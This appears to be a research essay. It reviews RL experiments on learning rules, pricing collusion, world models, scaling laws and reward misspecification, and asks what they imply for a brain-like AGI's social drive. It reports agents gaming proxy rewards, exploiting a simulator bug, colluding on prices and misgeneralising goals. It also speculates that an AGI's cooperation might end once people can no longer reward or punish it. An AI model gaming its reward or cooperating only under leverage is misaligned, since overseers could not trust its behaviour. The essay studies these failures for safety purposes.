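In a single round, defecting always earns an agent 1 more unit of reward than cooperating, but both agents do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents remember only the previous round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The discount factor is 0.96 per round.

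Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the other agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Cooperating throughout then earns a discounted total of −25, while defecting throughout earns −48. If the other agent always defects, cooperating earns −75 and defecting earns −50. Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, in which neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

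Foerster and colleagues call the first rule naive learning. Each agent adjusts its policy parameters θ in whatever direction raises its own expected total reward *V*, as if the other agent would never change. The second rule, called LOLA after the title of the paper, adds a term for the other agent's learning. For agent 1, the full update is

$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$

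The first term is the naive rule with step size δ. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from changes in agent 2's policy, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and η is the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects from agent 2.

A simpler game with invented payoffs shows how the extra term can reverse the course of learning. Let *y* be how much agent 2 cooperates and *x* how much of that cooperation agent 1 returns, both between 0 and 1. Receiving cooperation is worth 2 and giving it costs 1, so

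$V^1 = 2y - xy, \qquad V^2 = 2xy - y$

Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0.5. Returning favours lowers agent 1's payoff, so its naive gradient is −*y*, or −0.5, and *x* falls. Agent 2 gains from cooperating only while *x* is above 0.5, so it gradually stops cooperating. If agent 1 uses LOLA with η = 0.5, the extra term adds (2 − 0.5) × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the gradient, which becomes +1. Now *x* rises and agent 2 learns to cooperate, although it is still a naive learner and the payoffs are the same.

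In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents. The naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the −2 that constant mutual defection gives. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit-for-tat. Both kinds calculated their gradients exactly. When they estimated the gradients from sampled games instead, as deep RL agents do, the naive learners again averaged −1.98 and the LOLA agents averaged −1.17.

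The researchers also tried both rules on a grid, with recurrent neural networks as policies. A red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for picking up any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins the LOLA agents took were their own colour.

But the LOLA agents also had access to each other's policy parameters, which would be impossible with a human partner. When they had to infer the parameters from each other's behaviour, the share of own-colour coins they collected fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they had collected coins regardless of colour. Much of the cooperation on the grid therefore depended on this access as well as on the learning rule.

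LOLA agents cooperate because it raises their own reward. When one of them played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent did better than its partner (−1.28 per round versus −1.54). Two LOLA agents got −1.04 each. Switching one of them to a version that models its partner as a LOLA agent made both do slightly worse.

Later work found that LOLA is sensitive to other details. *COLA* (2022) reports that a LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner even when the opponent also uses LOLA, and that LOLA can move agents away from stable points where their learning should settle. *LOQA* (2024) describes a successor, POLA, which, unlike LOLA, does not depend on how the program parameterises the policy. Two LOLA agents with the same payoffs and the same initial behaviour could therefore learn to behave differently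 because their programs encode the same policy in different numbers.

A brain-like AGI would presumably know, even without access to people's parameters, that they learn from how it treats them. If naive learners with a weak social drive betray each other in a simulation, the cause may be their learning algorithm rather than the weak drive, and an AGI with the same drive might cooperate. That wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because cooperation based on reciprocity could end once people could no longer reward or punish the AGI.

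### Learning about one price or all of them

In a similar experiment, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two firms that sell the same product, each with a Q-learning agent that sets its price. The product costs 2 to supply. Customers pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the sales if their prices are equal. The agents choose among 100 prices and care only about profit in the current period. In equilibrium both charge 2.03 or both charge 2.13, just above cost, whereas a monopolist would charge 10.

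Some agents used asynchronous updating, the ordinary Q-learning rule, which changes only the stored value of the price just charged. Others used synchronous updating, which works out what each of the 100 possible prices would have earned against the rival's price and updates all their values. Both kinds had a learning rate of 0.1 and random starting values between 10 and 20. The synchronous agents settled on a price of 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods. The asynchronous agents took thousands of periods and ended at a median price of 8.34, never below 5.06.

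These agents had no memory of past prices and placed no value on future profits, so they could not have been colluding in the usual sense, where each firm keeps its price high because the other would punish it for undercutting.

The high prices come from outdated values. The starting values are higher than any possible profit, so every price at first earns less than its stored value, and the agents keep switching prices. Suppose that after a long search both happen to charge 8 and earn 3 each. Either agent could earn almost 6 by charging slightly less. But it tried those lower prices earlier, when its rival charged even less and took all the customers, so it has stored low values for them and doesn't try them again. The synchronous agent recalculates these values every period, so it undercuts its rival.

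The synchronous agent also has more information, since it must know the rival's price and how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues therefore tested a third kind of agent that knows only that a higher price never brings more customers. This agent lowers the stored value of a higher price if earning that value would require more sales than the firm has just made. It raises the stored value of a lower price if that price would have earned more than its stored value even with the same sales. The median price was 2.13 and the highest was 3.84. This small piece of economic knowledge was enough to remove most of the effect, but it was still extra knowledge, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of how an agent learns from the effect of what it knows.

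Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, varied the number of firms, with 1,000 runs for each number.

| Number of firms | Median price, synchronous | Median price, asynchronous | Asynchronous runs that ended above equilibrium prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Not applicable |
| 2 | 2.13 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
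| 5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

With a single firm, the two learners seem to differ only in speed. With ten firms, they again reach almost the same prices. How much the learning rule matters therefore depends on the environment, and two learners that agree in one simulation may disagree in another.

The synchronous agents' competitive pricing also depended on their short-sightedness. In another experiment, two agents remembered the last prices and valued future profits with a discount factor of 0.95. The median price was 6.25 for synchronous agents and 10 for asynchronous ones, although the highest equilibrium price for a single period was only about 2.5. The synchronous agents still charged less than the asynchronous ones, but they no longer priced competitively. A brain-like AGI would presumably care about the future, so the result for short-sighted agents is less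 relevant.

More exploration lowered the asynchronous agents' prices, but not to the competitive level. Asker and colleagues let two short-sighted agents try random prices for 10,000 periods, then turned exploration off and waited for prices to settle. At the highest exploration rate tested, the agents were still choosing at random about 40% of the time when exploration ended and had tried every price at least 48 times, yet the median final price was 4.15. However, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning agents with a high enough rate of random exploration did not collude at all. The result may therefore depend on how researchers organise exploration as well as on how much they allow.

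A sympathetic agent could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it tries to comfort its companion early in training, when it is still clumsy, and fails. The stored value of comforting falls, and the agent may never discover that it could now succeed. A learner that also re-estimates the value of actions it didn't take has a better chance of finding out. Byrnes's architecture resembles that learner in that it can evaluate a plan by thinking of it, but the evaluation would be only as good as its world model and learned predictors.

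### From simple pricing agents to deep ones

Economists also draw conclusions about strong learners from weak ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in most studies, researchers use Q-learning with a table and argue that if such simple algorithms can learn to collude, more complex ones will be even more dangerous. This argument can already be tested, unlike the corresponding one about brain-like AGI.

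*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares tabular Q-learning with three deep RL algorithms (DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic) in three model markets. The tabular agents tended to collude in all three. The deep learners always colluded when firms had limited production capacity. When customers saw the firms' products as different, some combinations led to collusion and others to competition. In the standard market with identical products, one version of PPO reached competitive prices in some cases and collusive prices in others, while the remaining algorithms either colluded or ended at widely scattered prices.

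The simple learners' behavior correctly indicated that deep learners could collude, but it was a poor guide to how regularly they would. In some markets the more complex learners colluded less, so complexity doesn't always make collusion worse. The results support the weakest of the three claims set out earlier, that a failure can occur, more strongly than any claim about how often it occurs.

Comparisons among the deep learners are also hard to summarise. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), where firms had a limited stock to sell, PPO averaged 0.43 on an index of collusion and DQN averaged 0.23. With both algorithms, prices first fell to the competitive level and later rose together. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes one study in which DQN agents did not collude and another in which they learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning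 agents but ended with lower profits. In the second study, a DQN agent competing against an ordinary Q-learning agent exploited the slower learner instead of colluding with it.

That last result is relevant to any test in which all the agents use the same algorithm. An AGI would live among people, who learn differently and more slowly. Two identical sympathetic agents on a grid may treat each other well partly because they are evenly matched, so researchers should also pair agents that learn differently.

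### World models in unfamiliar levels

The agents discussed so far had no world model in the sense that matters for Byrnes's architecture. MuZero has one, and *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it helps in new situations. The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game for 30 million frames, then played levels it had never seen.

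The simplest agent used Q-learning but shared MuZero's code, network architecture and method of replaying experience. A second agent added a world model that predicts five steps ahead, which improved what the network learned but played no part in choosing actions. MuZero also uses its model to search through possible moves, and it learns from the results of the search.

Three other agents combined MuZero with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data without rewards. One learned to reconstruct the game image. Another learned to distinguish frames close together in time from unrelated ones (contrastive learning), and the third learned to predict its own future internal representations.

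| Agent | Average score on new levels (0 = lowest possible, 1 = highest) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a world model used only in training | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with picture reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 |
| MuZero with prediction of its own representations | 0.64 |

Learning a world model added 0.09 to the score even when the agent didn't plan with it. Using the model to act and improve training added another 0.05. The best form of self-supervised learning added 0.14, so the largest gain came from a better understanding of the game rather than from more search. MuZero's world model learns only to predict rewards, values and actions. In one game, the version that also reconstructed pictures could predict where a character would be several steps later, while ordinary MuZero kept precise information only about the present.

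These differences do not isolate the effect of planning, because the agents also collected different experience. The Q-learning agents explored by taking occasional random actions, whereas MuZero used its search to choose which moves to try. The scores are medians of only three or five training runs. Anand and colleagues suspect that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, may be enough in these games, so the results do not show what deep planning would do.

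Self-supervised learning barely improved MuZero's score on new levels when the agent trained on only ten, but it helped a great deal with 100 or more. A test using ten training levels would therefore have made self-supervised learning look unimportant. The agents also differed on new levels when they were equally good in training, so two learners with the same training reward may still behave differently elsewhere.

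World models helped less when the reward function changed. In a second set of experiments, agents learned to control a simulated robot arm on either 10 or 45 tasks, then attempted new tasks without further training. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at new tasks and Q-learning in 6.8%. After training on 45, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% and Q-learning in 10.8%. Adding picture reconstruction made little difference. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may over-represent what mattered in the training tasks. If so, a model that had learned only from rewards for food might represent a companion's feelings poorly when a social drive first became active.

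These scores measure skill, not which goal the agent is pursuing. CoinRun is one of the 16 Procgen games, and on its ordinary levels an agent that pursues the coin scores the same as one that heads for the wall. When a world model raises the score, the agent may just have become better at reaching the wall.

Researchers could test whether world models reduce goal misgeneralisation by training all six agents on CoinRun and then moving the coin. Self-supervised learning might give an agent a clearer representation of the coin, but the agent would not learn from it whether the coin or the wall had earned the reward. A planner that associated the reward with the wall would reach the wall more efficiently. A good world model could also help an agent that keeps learning to correct its mistake sooner, so researchers should test the agents both with and without further learning. Running the same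 experiment with Dreamer, which acts from its policy without searching, would help separate the effect of having a world model from the effect of planning with it when choosing actions.

### Plans in agents without a world model

A model-free agent with memory may learn to plan without being given a world model. All these comparisons leave out that possibility because they treat planning as something a programmer either builds into an agent or doesn't.

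Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for signs of this in ForageWorld, a simulated environment they developed with colleagues. The agent lives on a grid of 96 × 96 squares and sees only its immediate surroundings. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new landscape. The researchers gave the agent a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, and trained it with PPO.

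In each new landscape, the agent first explored in loops that returned to its starting point, then travelled more directly between the patches it had found. It preferred patches that it had visited recently and that had supplied more food. A separate program could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy from the network's internal state. The training had not rewarded the agent for planning or for building a world model.

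Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of implicit planning, but an agent that habitually walks to the last good patch would also be predictable, even if it never compared that route with another. The researchers also gave the network the additional task of tracking its position relative to the starting point. This significantly changed the agent's internal representations, so the result doesn't show what PPO alone would produce. A more demanding test would put an obstacle in the agent's view and check whether the predicted route changed before the agent reached the obstacle.

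*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied the question in Sokoban, a puzzle game that is harder to play by habit. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no explicit world model and learned by ordinary model-free training, but its recurrent network performed several rounds of internal computation before each move.

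Bush and colleagues define planning at the moment of decision roughly as choosing actions by predicting and evaluating their long-run consequences. They looked in the network's internal activity for representations of concepts relevant to the game and concluded that the agent had learned to plan in this sense. They describe this as the first mechanistic evidence of planning in a model-free agent. Earlier researchers had observed that this type of agent behaved as though it planned, but behaviour alone could not show how it chose its moves.

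The label "model-free" is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do. The agent in the two-lever example stored one value for each lever and could not revise it without pressing the lever, but a recurrent PPO agent may not have this limitation. If such an agent fails to help its companion, we can't assume that it failed for lack of planning or that a planner would do better. The label "model-based" doesn't guarantee much foresight either, since an agent with that label may look only one step ahead.

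This makes transfer from PPO agents somewhat more plausible than a strict division between habit and planning would suggest, at least if the agents trained in an environment that rewards foresight. Most grids with one companion don't, because an agent can earn the reward by simply reacting to what it sees. A PPO agent probably learns little planning there, though it may learn a good deal in a richer environment. The Sokoban agent's skill also came from training on boxes and walls, and nothing suggests that it could predict how a person would react to a lie. Researchers who want to know whether planning affects a social drive should therefore test whether each trained agent plans, and about what, rather than assume the answer from its algorithm.

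### A fixed social drive with different learners

None of these experiments compared learning algorithms in agents with the same social drive. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma and the price wars maximised their own payoffs, and the others played video games, moved a robot arm, looked for food or pushed boxes. The experiments show that changing the learning algorithm can change social behaviour a lot, but not how much it would change the behaviour of agents with Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward.

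The prisoner's dilemma suggests that the answer depends on the strength of the drive. Suppose each agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the other's payoff, which is a crude form of sympathy. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives −1 − λ and defecting gives −3λ. If the other defects, cooperating gives −3 and defecting gives −2 − 2λ. In both cases, cooperating is better by

$2\lambda - 1$

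When λ is 0, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, as in the original game. When λ is above 0.5, cooperating gives the higher payoff in every round, so even naive learners would have an immediate incentive to cooperate, and the gap between them and LOLA agents would probably shrink or disappear. Between 0 and 0.5, defecting still gives the higher immediate payoff, and the outcome could depend on the learning rule. Researchers who tested only λ = 1 might therefore conclude that sympathy works with any learner, while those who tested only λ = 0.3 might conclude that everything depends on the learner.

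This calculation takes the other agent's payoff as given. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, however, depends on the learner's beliefs about the other's feelings, and different learners could form different beliefs. A learner with a good world model might recognise distress that another misses, or discover the picture of a relieved face from the earlier example. Strengthening the drive would not remove these differences, and could make the picture more attractive.

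A direct test would give the same sympathy drive to ordinary PPO, PPO with a recurrent network, Dreamer and MuZero, in the same environment and with the same observations. The observations must match because, as the pricing experiments show, an agent with more information may behave better for that reason alone. The test would need to vary λ and the number of agents, since both can determine whether the learning rule matters. It would also need to include situations that separate helping from looking away, and let some agents continue to learn during the test. If all four learners helped over a wide range of λ, this would be better evidence for transfer than any number of runs with PPO alone. The test would still leave out most of what distinguishes Byrnes's architecture, including its Thought Assessors and the Steering Subsystem's ability to override the critic.

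## Experiments that change size, training length and variety

However many learning algorithms researchers compare, small networks and short training runs can't show what happens at a larger scale. The difference in scale is easy to estimate. The maze agents that Brown and Young described in 2026 have 4.8 million parameters and trained for 3 million steps per stage. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and twenty years contain about 4 × 10⁸ waking seconds. Counting a synapse as a parameter and a second as a step gives

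$\frac{10^{14}}{4.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 2 \times 10^{7}, \qquad \frac{4.2 \times 10^{8}}{3 \times 10^{6}} = 140$

The brain is therefore about 20 million times larger, while a twenty-year-old has only about 140 times as much experience.

Both comparisons are rough. Nobody knows how many adjustable numbers it would take to reproduce what one synapse does. Byrnes speaks of billions or trillions of parameters in the Learning Subsystem, and using one trillion lowers the ratio to about 200,000. Parameter count is an uncertain measure of size even for artificial networks. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes some networks in which a single layer held up to 90% of the parameters but did at most 2% of the computation.

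The experience ratio depends on how often a person makes a decision, and at ten decisions a second it rises to 1,400. Researchers can close this gap by training for longer, and some agents have already had more steps than a person has waking seconds in a lifetime. But people learn far more from each step. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a person playing the shooting game StarPilot scores about 20 points after a few episodes. By their formula, even an infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to match that, about 10,000 times as many as the person. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the person has already learned to see. For Dota 2, a more complicated game, their crude estimate of this factor is 100 to 1,000.

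### Scores that improve smoothly

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Such laws work well for language models, whose prediction error falls smoothly as they grow, but an RL agent's score can rise unevenly. In the game StarPilot, for example, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20.

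Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a quantity they call intrinsic performance. This is the smallest amount of computation that would train a network from the same family, of any size, to the same average score. They trained networks on three video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, using PPO or a close relative. In the video games, the widest networks had 512 times as many parameters as the narrowest. After an initial period of training, intrinsic performance *I* approximately followed the formula

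$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{q}$

*N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants that differ between environments. The first term is the shortfall due to limited size, and the second is that due to limited experience. Suppose each term is 0.1, and *p* and *q* are both 0.5. Making the network four times as large halves the first term, so the total falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Without more experience, no increase in size can bring the total below 0.1.

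The constants vary a lot between tasks. To use computation efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits, so constants from a grid world would be of little use for predicting how an agent learns in the open world. The researchers also can't use intrinsic performance to predict scores higher than any they have seen, because they need trained agents with those scores to calculate it.

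CoinRun has a simpler measure that does allow such predictions. On its easy levels, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to *I* to the power −0.40, so ten times as much well-used computation reduces the ratio to about 40% of its previous value. An agent that fails on 5% of levels would then fail on about 2%. This trend predicts the agent's skill, but not which goal it pursues.

The amount of training an agent needs also depends on how late its rewards come. In the digits task, Hilton and colleagues varied how far back in time the learning rule credited actions for a reward. Except when this span was short, the number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with it. Each digit was independent of the last, unlike events in social life. Still, a drive whose reward arrives late, as approval often does, may need longer training than one with immediate rewards.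 A researcher who trains both for the same number of steps could wrongly conclude that the delayed drive is weaker.

### Testing the forecasts

Most earlier studies did not check their scaling laws on larger runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained A2C, a model-free actor-critic algorithm, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, and converted the scores into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the higher score wins each level. The best agents' ratings rose by about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in computation. A lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of the levels.

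Zheng and colleagues fitted this trend to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then tested it on runs ten and a hundred times larger.

| Training computation | StarPilot, predicted | StarPilot, achieved | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ operations | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

They consider these forecasts accurate. The agents did keep improving, but both predictions for the largest runs were about 80 points too high. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added 98 points instead of the expected 224. This may be partly because the largest runs used one predicted network size, while the figures for 10¹⁸ are the best over several sizes. Two environments are too few to tell whether the trend was flattening.

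The forecasts were much worse when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the average score instead of the Elo rating, and in Craftax the formula did not even fit the smaller runs. But an Elo rating only ranks agents against one another. If looking away from a distressed companion earned more reward than helping, the agents that looked away most efficiently would have the highest ratings.

The Craftax agents also behaved differently as training continued. On most levels, a player has to defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain. Fighting is easier to learn than getting to the door, so the agents learned it first. At about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations they learned to reach the door, and they stopped fighting on the way even though fighting still earned reward.

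At the same time, the usual advantage of size briefly disappeared. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that swapping one skill for another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from more practice for the same computation. Something similar could happen to a social drive. If helping a companion is easy to learn but another activity earns more reward, agents may help early in training and stop later, while their total reward keeps rising.

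A2C has no world model, and Zheng and colleagues left model-based agents to future work. Dreamer, which is model-based, provides some evidence about such agents. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained Dreamer at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and one task in a three-dimensional world. Larger versions scored higher and needed fewer interactions. Hafner and colleagues also found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and less on learning to predict rewards. This is similar to Byrnes's scheme, in which the world model learns by predicting sensory input.

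Larger versions of Dreamer don't always do better, though. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025) reports that a larger Dreamer was better at making a simulated two-legged body run but worse at making a four-legged one walk. Even the version with 400 million parameters is 250,000 times smaller than the brain, if we again count synapses as parameters.

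### Larger networks with flawed rewards

Unlike in the experiments described so far, a higher score can mean a worse agent when the reward function is slightly wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on a proxy reward and then scored them with a true reward, which represented what the designers wanted. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

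| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell with size | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic cases, the agent controlled cars that had to join a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the cars join, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road and left them there. For example, suppose that twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and that if one more joined, all 21 would travel at 27. If that car stays on the slip road instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the proxy reward is higher even though the car never completes its journey.

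The small networks behaved well because they had not learned the policy that the proxy rewarded most, so their behaviour did not show what the larger networks would do. Researchers could still have caught the problem by using the proxy to score a handwritten policy that stops the joining car. Because the fault is in the reward function, we should expect the failure to transfer.

Greater ability did not reduce the true reward when the proxy favoured the same behaviour. In Riverraid, a game about shooting enemies from a plane, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

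Whether two of the five failures are really failures depends on what one counts as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure because it cost more. In the pandemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see the danger. Some designers might prefer these results. Designers could also disagree about an agent that relieves a companion's distress against the companion's wishes.

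Training length and precision of control also made a difference. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. With more training, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell. What appears to be the same proxy caused no such fall when they varied the network's size, so researchers who varied only size would have thought it harmless. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

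The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, even for agents that exploited the difference between them, so checking for a positive correlation would not have caught most of these failures.

Pan and colleagues also tried using a small, well-behaved agent to detect bad behaviour in another agent by measuring how differently the two would act in the same situations. They tested three versions of this detector on five tasks. The best version for each task ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one in 71% to 89% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But every version scored below 60% on at least one task, and researchers facing a new task would not know which version to use. Such a detector would also have trouble distinguishing an AGI that helps in a new way from one that has stopped helping.

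### New strategies after long training

New behaviour can appear late in training even if the network and the reward function stay the same. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move during the first 40% of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents get no direct reward for using objects.

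The agents learned by PPO, with a network of 1.6 million parameters. Their strategies appeared in this order:

| Episodes of training, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
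| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers eventually learned to ride boxes, because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box that it is holding. Baker and colleagues had thought that locking the ramps would be the last strategy, since it seemed to leave the seekers without tools. Anyone who had stopped training at 300 million episodes would have seen nothing new for the previous 190 million and might reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

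The teams' rewards did not reliably reflect these changes. For example, the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues therefore also recorded how far the agents moved each type of object and how many objects they locked. Researchers testing a social drive should likewise record what the agent does to its companion as well as its reward.

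The late strategies emerged partly because the opponents kept learning. Each new strategy pushed the other team to find a counter, whereas a single agent in a fixed maze would face no such pressure. People would also adjust to an AGI, so hide-and-seek is the better comparison in this respect.

The amount of experience in each update also mattered. Baker and colleagues normally used batches of 64,000 short sequences, and reaching the fourth strategy, the ramp defence, took 31.7 billion steps, about 75 times the number of waking seconds in twenty years. Batches of 32,000 worked almost as well, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. A researcher with a smaller computer could have used the same agents, rewards and world and never seen the ramp defence.

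Baker and colleagues kept the network the same size, while *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) varied its depth, the number of layers that process an observation one after another. Most recent RL studies use about two to five layers, but this one used up to 1,024. Its agents received no rewards and learned, through exploration, to reach whatever goal they were given. Greater depth made them 2 to 50 times better at simulated movement and object handling, and it also changed the kinds of behaviour they learned.

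These agents had no reward function, so the result doesn't show how depth would affect a sympathy drive. It does show that different ways of enlarging a network can have different effects. Zheng and colleagues made their StarPilot networks wider but kept the number of layers fixed. A smooth trend across such a series is weak evidence about deeper networks, and brains differ from PPO agents in more than width and depth.

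### More varied training

An agent may learn little from more steps in the same few situations. Baker and colleagues normally changed the walls, the rooms and the number of objects and players between episodes. When they reduced this variety, fewer of the six strategies appeared, and the agents sometimes settled on simpler ones, such as running away while using a box as a moving shield. So the agents learned the ramp defence in 31.7 billion steps only because their world was varied enough to make it worth learning.

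Variety also affects which goals an agent pursues. Moving a few coins was enough to change what many of the CoinRun agents pursued. Brown and Young found that agents whose training goals had more distinct colours and shapes later pursued more kinds of object. For a social drive, training with many different companions might lead an agent to care about strangers, but it might equally lead the agent to treat dolls and pictures as companions. Including things that look like companions but have no feelings matters more than the number of companions, since only these things would teach the agent the difference.

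The effects of size and variety can also depend on each other. In the Procgen experiments of Anand and colleagues, the benefit of self-supervised learning was small with ten training levels and large with a hundred. A larger network might show no advantage on a grid with one companion because there is nothing more to learn. To find out how size affects a drive, researchers should therefore increase size and variety together as well as separately. Few do this, because the number of training runs multiplies. Five sizes, five training lengths, five levels of variety and ten seeds would take 1,250 runs for a single reward function.

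### Language models

Language models are the largest systems that developers train with reinforcement learning, but they are a poor stand-in for a brain-like learner, because they pick up human concepts and a habit of imitating people from human text before they receive any reward. Brown and Young cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, Nature, January 2026), which reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, a result that resembles goal misgeneralisation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model and need not involve rewards, so this is at best indirect evidence about RL. Researchers have to repeat the same fine-tuning on models of many sizes to find out whether the effect depends on size. Scaling studies of RL in language models also exist, but Zheng and colleagues note that these concern quantities specific to the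 field, such as the pass rate on a particular dataset.

### When to trust a trend

Even the most successful of these forecasts covered only a tiny part of the gap in scale between its agents and a brain. If training computation is proportional to size times experience, the ratios of 20 million and 140 multiply to about 3 billion, or nine and a half tenfold increases. Zheng and colleagues tested their trend over two tenfold increases, in the same games they had fitted it to, and it was too optimistic at the second. We can't expect a trend in small agents to predict how often a brain-like AGI would help people.

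Predicting the direction of a change is more realistic. If helping earns more reward than any alternative, a more capable learner has no incentive to stop, so a rising trend in helping is a good reason to expect more of it at the next size. The agents that learned to survive in Riverraid without shooting were roughly in this situation. If some alternative earns more, as in the traffic simulation, helping may be rising only because the agents haven't found that alternative yet.

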